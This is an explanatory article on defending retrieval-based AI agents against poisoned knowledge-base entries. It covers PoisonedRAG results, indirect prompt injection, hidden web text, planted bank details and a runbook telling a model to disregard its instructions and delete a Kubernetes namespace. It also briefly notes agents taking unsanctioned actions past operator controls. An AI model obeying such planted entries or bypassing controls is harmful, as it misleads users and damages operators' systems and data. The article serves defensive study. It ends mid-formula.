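# Defending AI agents against false and malicious entries in their knowledge bases

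## How an agent uses a knowledge base and how a bad entry reaches it

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search function, an email account or a payment system. Training gives a model general knowledge but little about one company's policies or one customer's order, so developers connect the agent to a knowledge base, which is any store of text from which the agent retrieves. It may hold product manuals, wiki pages, support tickets, runbooks (written procedures for operations staff) or notes that the agent itself saved earlier. Each item the agent can retrieve, whether a whole page or a short passage, is an entry. Agents usually get entries through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds the entries relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question.

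RAG lets a company change the information its agent uses by editing a page, without retraining the model. Anyone who can write an entry can therefore change what the agent tells people and what it does. Some bad entries are honest mistakes or old pages that nobody deleted. Others come from an adversary who wants to mislead the agent, give it orders or get private data out of it.

### One refund entry in five versions

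Take a retailer whose support agent can read orders, issue refunds and send email. The retailer gives refunds for 30 days after delivery, and an entry in the agent's knowledge base sets out that rule. The entry could exist in any of these versions:

| Version | What the entry contains | How it got there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A refund period of 30 days | The policy team wrote it this year |
| Outdated | A refund period of 14 days | The policy team wrote it years ago and nobody removed it |
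| Planted, with a false figure | A refund period of 45 days | An adversary put it there |
| Planted, with an order | The right period, plus an instruction to skip a check before paying | An adversary put it there |
| Planted, to leak data | The right period, plus text that makes the agent send customer details to an outsider | An adversary put it there |

Each false entry leads to wrong decisions only when a customer writes in within a certain range of days after delivery. An agent that relies on the 45-day entry correctly handles a request made after 20 days and correctly refuses one made after 60, so the retailer loses money only on requests between day 31 and day 45. An agent that relies on the 14-day entry turns away customers who are owed a refund if they write in between day 15 and day 30. Someone who checked a handful of ordinary conversations could easily miss both errors.

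### From a written page to a payment

The correct entry starts as a page that someone on the policy team saves in the company wiki. An ingestion program copies the page, strips out the formatting and cuts the text into passages, often about a paragraph long. Cutting the text can do harm, because a heading that marks a page as old policy may end up in a different passage from the 14-day figure.

An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The system computes these vectors in advance and stores them in an index. When a customer asks about a refund, the retriever (the component that ranks entries by relevance) turns the question Q into a vector too and compares it with the vector of every passage T:

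score(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T))

Here f is the embedding model and Sim is a measure of closeness, usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores; k is 5 in many experiments. The score does not measure whether a passage is true. The 14-day, 30-day and 45-day entries differ by one number, so they will score almost the same, and the retriever may return all three.

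Next, the software joins three pieces of text into one prompt. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the prompt as the developer's standing instructions, then the retrieved passages, then the user's question. The model generates its answer from the whole prompt.

An agent repeats this path several times. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the software adds the result to the prompt before the model chooses the next one. For a refund, the agent might search the policy, read the order, count the days since delivery, issue the payment and email the customer. The refund entry found by the search is still in the prompt when the agent decides whether to pay. A false figure in that entry can make the agent issue a wrong payment, whereas in a plain question-answering system it would produce a wrong sentence, which a person may or may not act on.

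### Who can write at each point

Staff write the policy pages, and a malicious employee can use the same editing rights to plant bad entries. Customers write more of a typical support knowledge base than its owners may realise. If the retailer indexes resolved tickets so that the agent can learn from past cases, a customer's remark about refund periods becomes an entry alongside the official policy. Outsiders can add entries too because, according to Chen and colleagues, many systems stay current by automatically gathering text from forums, code repositories and social media, where anybody can post.

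Agents also write entries themselves. When an agent condenses customer tickets into wiki pages, it carries over whatever the customers wrote, which then looks like in-house text. Agents save notes for their own use too, and a false note can resurface weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that so far researchers have demonstrated this more than criminals have. In the same article, a threat researcher at the security company Netskope says customer-service agents are especially vulnerable because they process so much outside text.

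The ingestion program can give the agent text that people don't see. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* (August 2026) describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint in which a web page contained text invisible to human visitors. The program that extracted the page's text passed on both the visible and the hidden parts. An editor who approved that page in a browser would not have seen the hidden text.

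Some text enters the prompt from a tool call instead of the knowledge base, for example when the agent opens an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and responses from other programs as places where an attacker might leave content, and stresses that the attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent.

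Most published attacks begin by tampering with stored entries, but few published defences intervene at that stage. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the literature up to April 2026 by the stage at which each attack or defence first intervenes. Of 64 papers mainly about attacks, 42 describe attacks that tamper with the knowledge base before retrieval. Only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defences cover defences that work at that stage, by controlling what gets in, recording where it came from or removing it afterwards. The other defences first intervene when somebody asks a question, after the bad entry is already in the store.

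### Commands and reference text in one stream

The retailer intends its refund page as reference material, so the agent should not treat any sentence on it as an instruction. Conventional software can enforce this rule because it keeps code separate from data. But a language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's question and the retrieved passages as a single sequence of text.

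*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) formalizes the difficulty by treating the input as a trusted part s followed by an untrusted part u. The model first turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, using the same function for s and u. No tag marks which vectors came from the developer and which from a stranger, so the model has to infer any distinction from the text itself.

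Developers put markers around retrieved passages, label them as documents and warn the model not to obey any instructions in them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these measures useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary. David C likewise writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no such boundary inside a prompt.

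An injected instruction is text in an entry that tries to direct the agent against the wishes of its user or operator. Researchers call this technique indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The source has no authority over the agent, but its text arrives through the same channel as text that does, and the injection exploits this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of the live web, adds that the consequences grow when the model can act, because a hostile page can then trigger unintended actions or expose private information as well as bias an answer.

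The planted 45-day figure needs none of this. It contains no instructions, and an agent that accepts it as true is using its knowledge base as the developer intended.

### What a planted entry has to achieve

A planted entry works only if the retriever returns it for a relevant question and it then changes the model's output. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues; preprint 2024, USENIX Security 2025) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition, and showed that an adversary could meet both in a knowledge base of millions of texts.

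The experiment used three public question sets, each with its own knowledge base: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS MARCO (8.8 million). The researchers drew 100 questions with a single factual answer from each set, had OpenAI's GPT-4 propose a wrong answer to each, and checked by hand that it was wrong. Then they added five planted texts per question. In the stricter of two settings, the adversary could not see the knowledge base, the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the system gave the adversary's chosen answer to 97% of the questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Across eight models, the rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Without planted texts, PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the same questions correctly.

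Those results are weaker evidence than they look, because the adversary planted five texts and the retriever returned five. The planted texts made up 96% of what the retriever returned on Natural Questions and all of it on HotpotQA, so the model was not choosing the false account over a true one. In the retailer example, every search result would give 45 days.

Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted. With one planted text, the system gave the adversary's answer 44% to 54% of the time, depending on the question set. With two, it did so 64% to 76% of the time, and with all five, 99% to 100%. The result for one planted text is much more worrying than the headline figure, though the other four texts did not always contain the right answer. Later attacks, including the one in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), use only one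 planted text per question.

Planted entries succeed much less often when more correct entries compete with them. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated the PoisonedRAG attack against a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and measured a 62% success rate on Natural Questions. Most of those questions retrieve only one correct text even without an attack. When the researchers added correct texts to the knowledge base, at two scales, the success rate fell to 11% and then 3%. On HotpotQA it fell from 81% to 20% and then 5%. A company's refund rule probably resembles the original test, where few correct texts were available, since most organisations try to keep a rule on one page.

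The retrieval condition is harder to meet than many demonstrations suggest. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) argues that earlier work often showed what happens after retrieval but not whether the retriever would return the hostile text for questions real users ask. Zou and colleagues did measure both retrieval and the effect on the answer. The retriever always returned texts that merely repeated the question, but these produced the wrong answer only 2% to 6% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but were not written to be retrieved succeeded on 69% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, although the retriever returned only about half of these texts.

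An agent that runs its own searches is somewhat harder to attack. When Zou and colleagues attacked an agent that alternated between reasoning and searching, they succeeded 72%, 58% and 52% of the time on the three question sets, well below the rates for the plain system. The most likely reason is that such an agent words its own searches, so a text written to match the user's exact question ranks lower. Zhang and colleagues give that explanation for a similar drop in multi-turn conversations, where software rewrites each question before the search. They also found that agents that retrieve past solutions from a memory store remained highly vulnerable.

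The models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and among the ten that Zhang and colleagues compared, Anthropic's Claude resisted markedly better than the rest. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current agent would behave. The share of the retrieved set that the adversary controls is more likely to still matter.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

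The percentages above are attack success rates, the share of test cases in which the agent gives the answer or takes the action the adversary wanted. The rate depends on how successes are identified. Zou and colleagues searched the model's replies for the exact text of the adversary's answer, then had people check. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, the text search gave 97% and the human check 92%. One reply that the text search had counted as a success said that John Williams wrote *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" but credited Andrew Lloyd Webber in this one.

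An agent can have a low attack success rate and still give wrong answers. When Zhang and colleagues measured a 62% attack success rate, 27% of the answers were correct and about a tenth were neither correct nor what the adversary wanted. A defence that made the agent refuse every refund question would bring the rate to zero but be useless to the retailer. Studies of defences therefore also need to report accuracy, both with and without an attack.

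Many defences rely on a detector, a program or model that labels an entry as acceptable or suspect. Its recall is the share of bad entries that it catches, and its false-alarm rate is the share of good entries that it flags. (Zou and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of planted texts that the retriever returns.) Both numbers are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags every entry has perfect recall.

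Bad entries are usually rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 entries, 10 of them bad, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector catches 9 of the bad entries but also flags about 100 good ones, so about 11 in 12 warnings are false. Somebody has to read all the flagged entries, or the agent loses about 100 good ones, perhaps including the one that gives 30 days.

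## False, instructing and data-leaking entries told apart

Counting a detector's false alarms requires first deciding which entries are bad, and an entry can be bad in several unrelated ways. The retailer's 14-day refund page is out of date, though its writers meant well. The planted page gives the right refund period but contains an instruction telling the agent to skip a check. A filter for suspicious commands would miss the outdated page, and a fact-checker comparing refund periods would miss the planted one.

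### Four questions about one entry

These faults can be told apart by asking whether the entry is true, whether it contains instructions for the agent and on whose authority, whether using it would send data to someone not entitled to it, and who wrote it and with what intent.

Whether an entry is true depends on the facts it describes. The 14-day page is false because the retailer now gives 30 days, and it would be just as false if an adversary had written it. Date and scope matter too, since a 30-day page can be right for online orders and wrong for purchases in a shop. An instruction such as "Check the delivery date first" is neither true nor false.

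Whether an entry has the authority to instruct the agent depends on the user's task and the operator's limits. The policy team may properly use its page to tell the agent to check a delivery date, but a similarly worded instruction is an injection when it goes against what the user and the operator want. Authority also covers only certain subjects. The policy team can set the refund period, but it has no authority to tell the agent to email the customer list to a supplier.

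Whether an entry leaks data depends on whose data it is and who would receive it. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as stored content that may support an answer only within the limits of a disclosure policy, and disclosure as releasing or reconstructing that content beyond those limits. Emailing order details to the customer who placed the order is proper, but emailing them to a stranger is a leak. The agent's tools also matter, because an entry that would make one agent leak records is harmless to an agent that cannot access them.

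An entry's text alone rarely shows who wrote it. The figure 45 could be a typing error by the policy team or the work of an adversary, and the page would look the same. An entry is planted if an adversary added or altered it, whatever it contains, so a planted entry can be true.

A yes or no to each question gives 16 combinations, and in 15 of them something is wrong. Here are nine, all from the same retailer:

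| Entry | False? | Injected instruction? | Leaks data? | Planted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 14-day page that staff forgot to delete | Yes | No | No | No |
| 45-day page from an adversary | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Well-meant note from a warehouse worker telling the agent to skip a check at Christmas | No | Yes | No | No |
| Right period, plus an adversary's order to skip the check | No | Yes | No | Yes |
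| Right period, plus an adversary's order to send customer details to an outsider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistyped email address for the firm's accountant, who gets a weekly refund list | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Adversary's address in place of the accountant's | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct address of a shared mailbox that a former contractor can still read | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correct 30-day page, saved by an adversary from a stolen staff account | No | No | No | Yes |

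The three rows about email addresses show that data can leak without any injected instruction. The agent is already assigned to send the weekly list, and the entry only supplies the address. Blocking every injected instruction would therefore not prevent these leaks.

The evidence for classifying an entry comes from different sources. The policy team knows the refund period, the operator knows who may direct the agent and who may receive data, and the wiki's edit history shows which account saved the page. One problem is often evidence of another, so someone who finds a planted instruction at the bottom of a page has good reason to doubt the refund period stated at the top.

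### How published schemes divide the field

Most published schemes assume an attack, so they have no category for the 14-day page. In *Through the Stealth Lens*, Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026) divide attacks on RAG systems into content poisoning, such as PoisonedRAG, which puts incorrect information into the retrieved passages, and instruction poisoning, which puts commands there. They expected false content to be harder for people to spot than commands, but report that both kinds left comparably detectable traces inside the model when the attack pushed it towards a wrong answer. Their defence assumes that the adversary wants a particular answer, which they say need not hold for attacks that extract private data. Their two classes therefore leave out the planted email address, at least when the adversary wants the data and does not care what the agent replies.

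The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts indirect prompt injection by the attacker's goal in the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, to corrupt its behaviour (an integrity attack) or to compromise privacy. NIST lists knowledge base poisoning as one technique for integrity attacks and cites PoisonedRAG as the example. A planted 45-day page is therefore indirect prompt injection in this scheme, even though it contains no instruction. The two uses of "injection" can mislead a buyer, because a product that detects injected instructions may do nothing about that page. For availability attacks, which the refund examples don't cover, NIST describes text that tells a model it may not use its search tool or that sends it into a long, pointless task. Such text usually fails on authority.

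MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. ATLAS defines *RAG Poisoning* by where the adversary puts malicious content, which is in data that a RAG system indexes. The content can be false information, injected instructions or what MITRE calls false RAG entries. A false RAG entry is a forged document, though what it says can be true. In *False RAG Entry Injection*, the adversary writes part of an ordinary entry so that the model mistakes that part for a separate retrieved document.

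Xu and colleagues come closer to asking separate questions about each attack, because they tag its goal, its stage, and whether it targets a known question or a range of future ones. Their confidentiality class mostly holds attacks that extract private text by asking the system crafted questions. These attacks need no bad entry, so the number of confidentiality attacks is a poor measure of how often entries leak data.

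The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026. OWASP (2026) says the list draws on thousands of real incidents. Five of the ten categories listed in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, relate to knowledge-base entries: prompt injection (ranked first), sensitive information disclosure (second), data and model poisoning (fifth), misinformation (seventh), and vector and embedding weaknesses (ninth).

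These categories were not designed to be mutually exclusive. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data Poisoning and Knowledge Base Contamination"), an article on the Taiwanese site iT邦幫忙, distinguishes three of them using the example of a refund policy that an outside editor changes from 30 days to 180. Data poisoning is about how untrusted content gets into data that the system trusts and stays there. Prompt injection is about whether the text tries to rewrite the model's task, which the 180-day page does not. The vector category covers tricks that make an entry rank higher in a search or that bypass the separation between one customer's data and another's. An adversary's order to skip a check would count as data poisoning when it enters the wiki and as prompt injection when the agent reads it.

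Unlike the other terms, misinformation describes the system's output. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* defines it as wrong or fabricated output that people or other programs act on as fact. This includes both answers based on a false entry and answers the model made up without any entry.

OWASP's second list, for agents, includes memory and context poisoning. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), one of the category's leads describes the concern that an agent may carry untrusted input into later work. The category is based on how long the bad text lasts, which none of the four questions covers. A false figure that affects one task when it appears in an email can affect hundreds if it is saved in a note.

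The schemes give the refund pages quite different labels:

| Scheme | Sorts by | 14-day page left by staff | Planted 45-day page | Planted order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | What the planted text contains | No class | Content poisoning | Instruction poisoning |
| NIST | The attacker's goal | No class | Integrity attack | Integrity attack |
| MITRE | The technique, here the route in | No class | RAG Poisoning | RAG Poisoning |
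| Xu and colleagues | Stage, goal and target | No class | Knowledge poisoning, against integrity | Knowledge poisoning, against integrity |
| OWASP | Type of risk | Misinformation, once the agent acts on it | Data and model poisoning | Data and model poisoning, then prompt injection |

Grading each entry as safe, suspicious or malicious combines three different judgments in one label. "Malicious" describes the author, "suspicious" describes how much a reviewer knows, and "safe" describes the effect of using the entry. The 14-day page is neither malicious nor safe, and a reviewer who knows its history would not find it suspicious. A single grade may still help order a review queue, provided someone records which question the entry failed.

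### Cases near the lines

The same sentence can be legitimate on one page and hostile on another. A router manual might contain the sentence "Hold the reset button for ten seconds to erase all settings", and an agent helping someone reset a router should use it. If the sentence appears in a news article while an agent that controls the home network is looking up football scores, somebody is probably trying to direct the agent. A detector that is given only the sentence, without the page or the user's request, cannot tell these cases apart. Even when the sentence comes from the manual, the agent should act on it only if the user wants to reset the router, and not if they asked how many ports it has.

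An entry can be false even if nobody wrote a false sentence. Under the heading "Policy until 2023", the line "refunds within 14 days" accurately describes an outdated policy, but it becomes a false entry once ingestion separates it from that heading. Whether an entry is false therefore has to be judged from the text the agent receives.

Non-malicious failures can also keep a planted entry in use. In Eric's test, the owners had withdrawn the 180-day policy from the list of valid sources, but the system had not yet rebuilt the searchable copy. The retriever still returned the 180-day version in all five runs. This result follows almost directly from the set-up, which used one document and returned one passage, and Eric predicted it. The case is still useful because it combines an adversary's false entry with an unfinished update that kept it in use.

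Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a supplier's invoice, and the supplier's page in the knowledge base contains an adversary's bank account number. The agent looks up the number and sends the money. A check on whether the agent has stayed on the user's task would find nothing wrong, because the instruction to pay came from the user, who had the right to give it, and not from the page. The entry is false and planted, but it passes the questions about authority and data. MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting* could include this case, since it covers content that an adversary writes to be retrieved and to influence a user, and that content need not include a prompt injection.

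A page can also state that all earlier refund pages are obsolete. This is a routine, helpful notice if the policy team wrote it, but a false claim about the team's decisions if an adversary did. The false claim works by leading the agent to ignore the correct pages. Someone could also phrase it as an order to disregard other search results, which would make it an injected instruction. Both versions aim at the same effect, so grammar is a weak reason to classify them differently. It is more useful to check whether the author has the authority to withdraw the earlier pages, however the entry is phrased.

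### A planted runbook, with and without a guard

Runbooks are the hardest case for separating information from instructions, because they consist of instructions. The page for a full disk lists which old files staff should delete, and an agent that follows it is doing its job. A rule that blocked every entry containing commands would block the runbooks too. The operator gives runbooks their authority by choosing them as the reference for certain faults, but often many more people can edit them than the operator means to take procedures from.

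Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriFleetRCA*, built a system where they could test this. It diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a cluster of computers. It collects logs and system events, picks the 25 most relevant lines, adds the runbooks and passes them all to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba that runs on a single graphics processor. The model returns a cause, the evidence for it, a step from the runbooks and a confidence score. The system can only advise, so it could do harm only if an engineer followed its advice. The researchers assumed an attacker who never touches the machine running the model and only edits the source of the runbooks, such as a wiki with many editors or a program that turns old tickets into entries.

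The researchers broke a test cluster in four ways, five times each: a program ran out of memory, an application pointed to a version that did not exist, a service was off, and a rule blocked all outgoing network traffic. Because they caused each fault, they knew the right answer. They analysed each of the 20 incidents in five configurations, for a total of 100 analyses.

One runbook contained a hostile instruction for the model to disregard its earlier instructions and delete the namespace, the part of the cluster that holds the application. In four configurations, a guard compared every runbook with a short list of text patterns typical of injected instructions and dropped any file that matched. In the fifth, the researchers switched the guard off.

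The guard rejected the hostile runbook in all 80 analyses run with it on. These amount to one result repeated 80 times, because a fixed list of patterns treats the same file the same way every time. With the guard off, the hostile runbook reached the model in all 20 analyses, but the model never recommended deleting the namespace. Patel and colleagues conclude that the guard prevented nothing in this experiment. They attribute the model's behaviour to the concrete evidence of the fault in the prompt, which the runbook contradicted. They would still keep the guard as a second barrier, because it adds almost no overhead and does not depend on the model's judgement.

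Zero out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%, by the method the researchers use for their other intervals, and the 20 analyses cover only four kinds of fault. The model named the right cause in 17 of 20 cases with the guard off and in 18 of 20 with it on in the matching configuration, so the hostile runbook did little visible harm to the diagnosis either. These figures depend on automatic grading, which the researchers loosened after the main run after finding that it marked correct answers wrong. The change altered 19 of the 100 scores.

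The wording of the hostile runbook matters more than the sample size. Patel and colleagues took the idea for their guard from an earlier system that rejects documents containing instructions instead of information. Its developers had tested it on question-answering texts, which should not contain commands. Ordinary runbooks do contain instructions, so the guard could work here only because the hostile one told its reader to ignore everything else, which an ordinary procedure does not do. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns suit exactly that wording and would miss a text that calmly presented the deletion as standard practice.

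The calm version would look like every other step in the store. It would falsely describe what the firm does, and it would also direct the agent without authority. Someone who knew the firm's procedures or checked who had edited the file could spot it. A reader with only the text would probably have to let it through, because a real runbook written when the namespace held only test data could give the same advice in the same words.

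### Whether intent should decide

If an honest runbook and a hostile one can be word for word the same, there is a case for leaving intent out of the decision to block. A customer whom the agent refuses on day 20 loses the refund whether the 14-day page is an oversight or sabotage. Eric makes the same point about leftover copies of withdrawn pages, where the model receives the same wrong content whether the cause is an attack or an operational failure. The software also can't observe motive, and at most sees the text and some record of where it came from. A rule that blocked only malicious entries would let through honest errors, as well as hostile entries that nobody had yet proved malicious.

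OWASP's incident data gives this argument some support. For the 2026 list, the organisers checked a vote among practitioners against 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. According to Invicti, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. OWASP's definition of misinformation does not require an adversary. But the category includes facts that models invented, so the figures do not show how often an honest mistake in a knowledge base was the cause.

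The response to a false entry should depend on the intent behind it. If the policy team left an old page up, the remedy is to correct the page and perhaps look for others of the same age. If an adversary planted it, someone has to find out which account saved it, whether the adversary still has access to that account, and what else the account changed. Messaging the author is a natural response to a mistake, but it would warn an adversary.

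US agencies are drawing a similar line in their guidance on incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A separate document from NIST and two security agencies, published on October 16, 2026, covers agents in training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody, including an adversary, instructed and that get past the operator's controls. The same damage, such as a deleted namespace, can therefore be classified differently depending on its cause. If the agent deleted the namespace unprompted, that could be a control incident. If it followed a planted runbook, the deletion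 belongs with ordinary attacks because the instruction came from an adversary. If it followed a genuine but outdated runbook, the instruction came from the operator, and the deletion seems to fit best in NIST's possible second part.

A rule that blocks entries only for harm would keep the correct 30-day page that an adversary saved from a stolen account, because the page does no harm today. But the adversary can still edit it later, and may have saved it to make the account look reliable. Most security teams would remove everything from that account until they had checked it, because of its author, even if they found no fault in the text. The harm rule can cover this case if hostile authorship counts as evidence that an entry is, or soon will be, false, instructing or data-leaking. I think this is the better approach, because it also works when the evidence about the author is weak. A doubtful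 source lowers confidence in a claim even if it proves nothing about motive.

### Wikipedia's separate models for damage and good faith

Wikipedia's ORES service scores each edit on whether it is damaging and, separately, on whether its author acted in good faith. Aaron Halfaker built it partly to help editors treat innocent mistakes more appropriately. Volunteers had long had tools that listed recent edits and undid any of them with one click. As a side effect, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence Aims to Make Wikipedia Friendlier and Better* (2015) reports, newcomers who unknowingly broke a rule could find their first contributions removed without explanation.

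Halfaker and Geiger (2019) say in *ORES* that they began by asking Wikipedians how they understood terms such as damage, vandalism and good faith. Wikipedia also gives volunteers who label edits for this kind of work separate definitions of constructive and good-faith edits. An edit is constructive if it improves the page. It is in good faith if the editor could reasonably have meant to improve the article, and volunteers should assume good faith unless they have a concrete reason to doubt it. According to the guidance, "Not all damaging edits are made in bad faith."

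The scores suggest that the gap between the two is substantial. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019)

 

applied both models to edits by several groups, after neutralising the features that identify who the editor is. For registered editors, the models rated 82.8% of contributions as good faith and only 72.1% as non-damaging. If those estimates are accurate, at least one edit in ten from this group was damaging and well meant, because the two percentages cannot otherwise differ by that much. The figures are model predictions, though, and no person checked each edit.

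Most of the edits the damage model flagged were acceptable. Halfaker and Geiger report its results on 19,445 English Wikipedia edits, of which 743 were damaging. It caught 412 of the damaging edits, a recall of 55%, and also flagged 713 of the 18,702 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of just under 4%. This many false alarms are tolerable when a person checks each flagged edit before undoing it, but much less so when software removes the text automatically.

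Even an imprecise score can greatly reduce how much people have to read. Halfaker and Geiger calculate that volunteers checking ten edits a minute would need 483 hours a day to review the 290,000 daily edits to Wikipedia across all languages. They say a reasonably good model can cut this to about 48 hours by selecting 10% of the edits for review, including almost all of the most blatant vandalism, but they don't claim the same for subtle changes.

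Editors could use the two scores together. ERCIM's *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a copy of the help page for the software behind Wikipedia, describes one filter for a contribution's quality and another for the user's intent. A volunteer can use both to find edits that are probably harmful but probably sincere, then undo the change and explain the rule to the newcomer. A company could sort flagged wiki pages the same way, sending sincere errors to the page's owner and the rest to its security team.

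Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, has since moved towards a single score. In *Help migrate WikiLoop*, its machine-learning team offers newer Revert Risk models as a more precise replacement for the damage and good-faith models. Revert Risk predicts whether an edit will need undoing, without separately judging the author. That prediction is close to the decision to block an entry. The announcement doesn't suggest that the team found the distinction between damage and good faith mistaken, but the change fits the view that software can decide whether text should stay up without settling why somebody wrote it.

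The good-faith label can miss a careful adversary, which matters more for a company's knowledge base than for an encyclopedia fighting vandals. Labellers presume good faith unless they see concrete evidence against it, and a model trained on their labels will learn the same presumption. If an adversary changed 30 days to 45 in a tidy, well-formatted edit, the model would most likely score the edit as sincere. A company that relied on the score would then send the planted entry to the policy team as a typing error.

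## Detecting injected instructions with classifiers

Wikipedia's damage model learned from edits that volunteers had labelled, and most detectors of injected instructions learn the same way. Developers collect texts with and without injected instructions, label them, and train a small language model to tell them apart. A company can run the detector on entries as they enter the knowledge base or as the retriever returns them. The agent and its model don't have to change, which is why ready-made safety toolkits include detectors, according to Liu (2026) in *Passing the Test You Trained On*.

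### Learning a boundary from examples

For each training text x, the detector outputs a score s(x) between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the texts. The penalty is −log s(x) for a text with an injected instruction and −log(1 − s(x)) for one without. A text with an injected instruction adds about 0.1 to the total if it scores 0.9 and 4.6 if it scores 0.01.

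The developer then picks a threshold t, and the detector flags every text that scores t or more. Lowering t catches more bad entries but also flags more good ones. Changing t doesn't change the order of the scores, so if a good entry scores 0.8 and a bad one 0.3, every threshold that catches the bad entry also flags the good one. Researchers measure the ordering with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad text scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

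A classifier separates malicious texts from harmless ones by whatever distinguished them in training, which may be vocabulary, so it could flag a harmless entry such as a retailer's page on recognising phishing emails. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors on harmless texts about security topics from public collections. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right), yet it flagged about a third of these harmless texts. No threshold on any of the three detectors Shire and Kim had trained themselves gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or fewer of these texts. Extra training on harmless texts that resemble attacks nearly eliminated false alarms on texts of the kind added, but barely reduced them on other texts. Shire and Kim chose the harmless test texts to provoke false alarms, so the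 rates overstate what a typical company would see.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A threshold should reflect what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an entry contains an injected instruction, C_false the cost of dropping a good entry and C_miss the cost of letting a bad one through. Dropping the entry has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and keeping it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Dropping is cheaper when

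p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives the same rule for the alerts that reach a company's security staff.

Suppose the retailer's support agent, which can issue payments, retrieves the refund entry. If the system drops a good entry, a member of staff has to handle the request, which costs $20. If the agent obeys a planted order to skip a check, the retailer loses $980 on average before somebody notices. The system should drop the entry when p, the probability that it contains an injected instruction, exceeds 20/1,000, or 2%. For an FAQ entry on opening hours, used by a website chatbot that has no tools, the threshold is 50%, because losing the entry costs $5 when the customer phones the shop and an injected instruction costs $5 in embarrassment. If each entry has a 10% chance of being bad, the system should drop the refund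 entry but keep the FAQ entry.

The difference comes from which agents retrieve the pages, not from the pages' subjects. If the payment agent also retrieves the FAQ, an instruction hidden among the opening hours could trigger a refund just as one on the policy page could. The FAQ's C_miss then rises to $980 and its threshold falls to 5/985, about 0.5%, which is stricter than the refund entry's. Limiting what an agent can do with its tools lowers C_miss, so the operator can tolerate entries that are more doubtful.

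The rule needs a probability, and a detector's score is usually something else. Developers often train on about as many bad texts as good ones, so even a well-calibrated score describes a world in which half of all entries are bad. If the true share of bad entries is π, the conversion is

p / (1 − p) = [s / (1 − s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

If 10 in a million entries are bad, an entry has to score above 0.9995 before p, the probability that it is bad, reaches the refund agent's 2% threshold. A default score threshold of 0.5 is not based on the costs behind that 2%.

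### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, run over that million-entry knowledge base, would catch practically all of the 10 bad entries and flag about 10,000 good ones, so about 0.1% of its flags would be right. At the refund agent's prices, dropping every flagged entry would prevent about $9,700 in losses but cost $200,000 in false alarms. Reading the flagged entries instead, at two minutes each, would take more than eight working weeks of staff time.

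Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. For recall R, false-alarm rate F and a share π of bad cases,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

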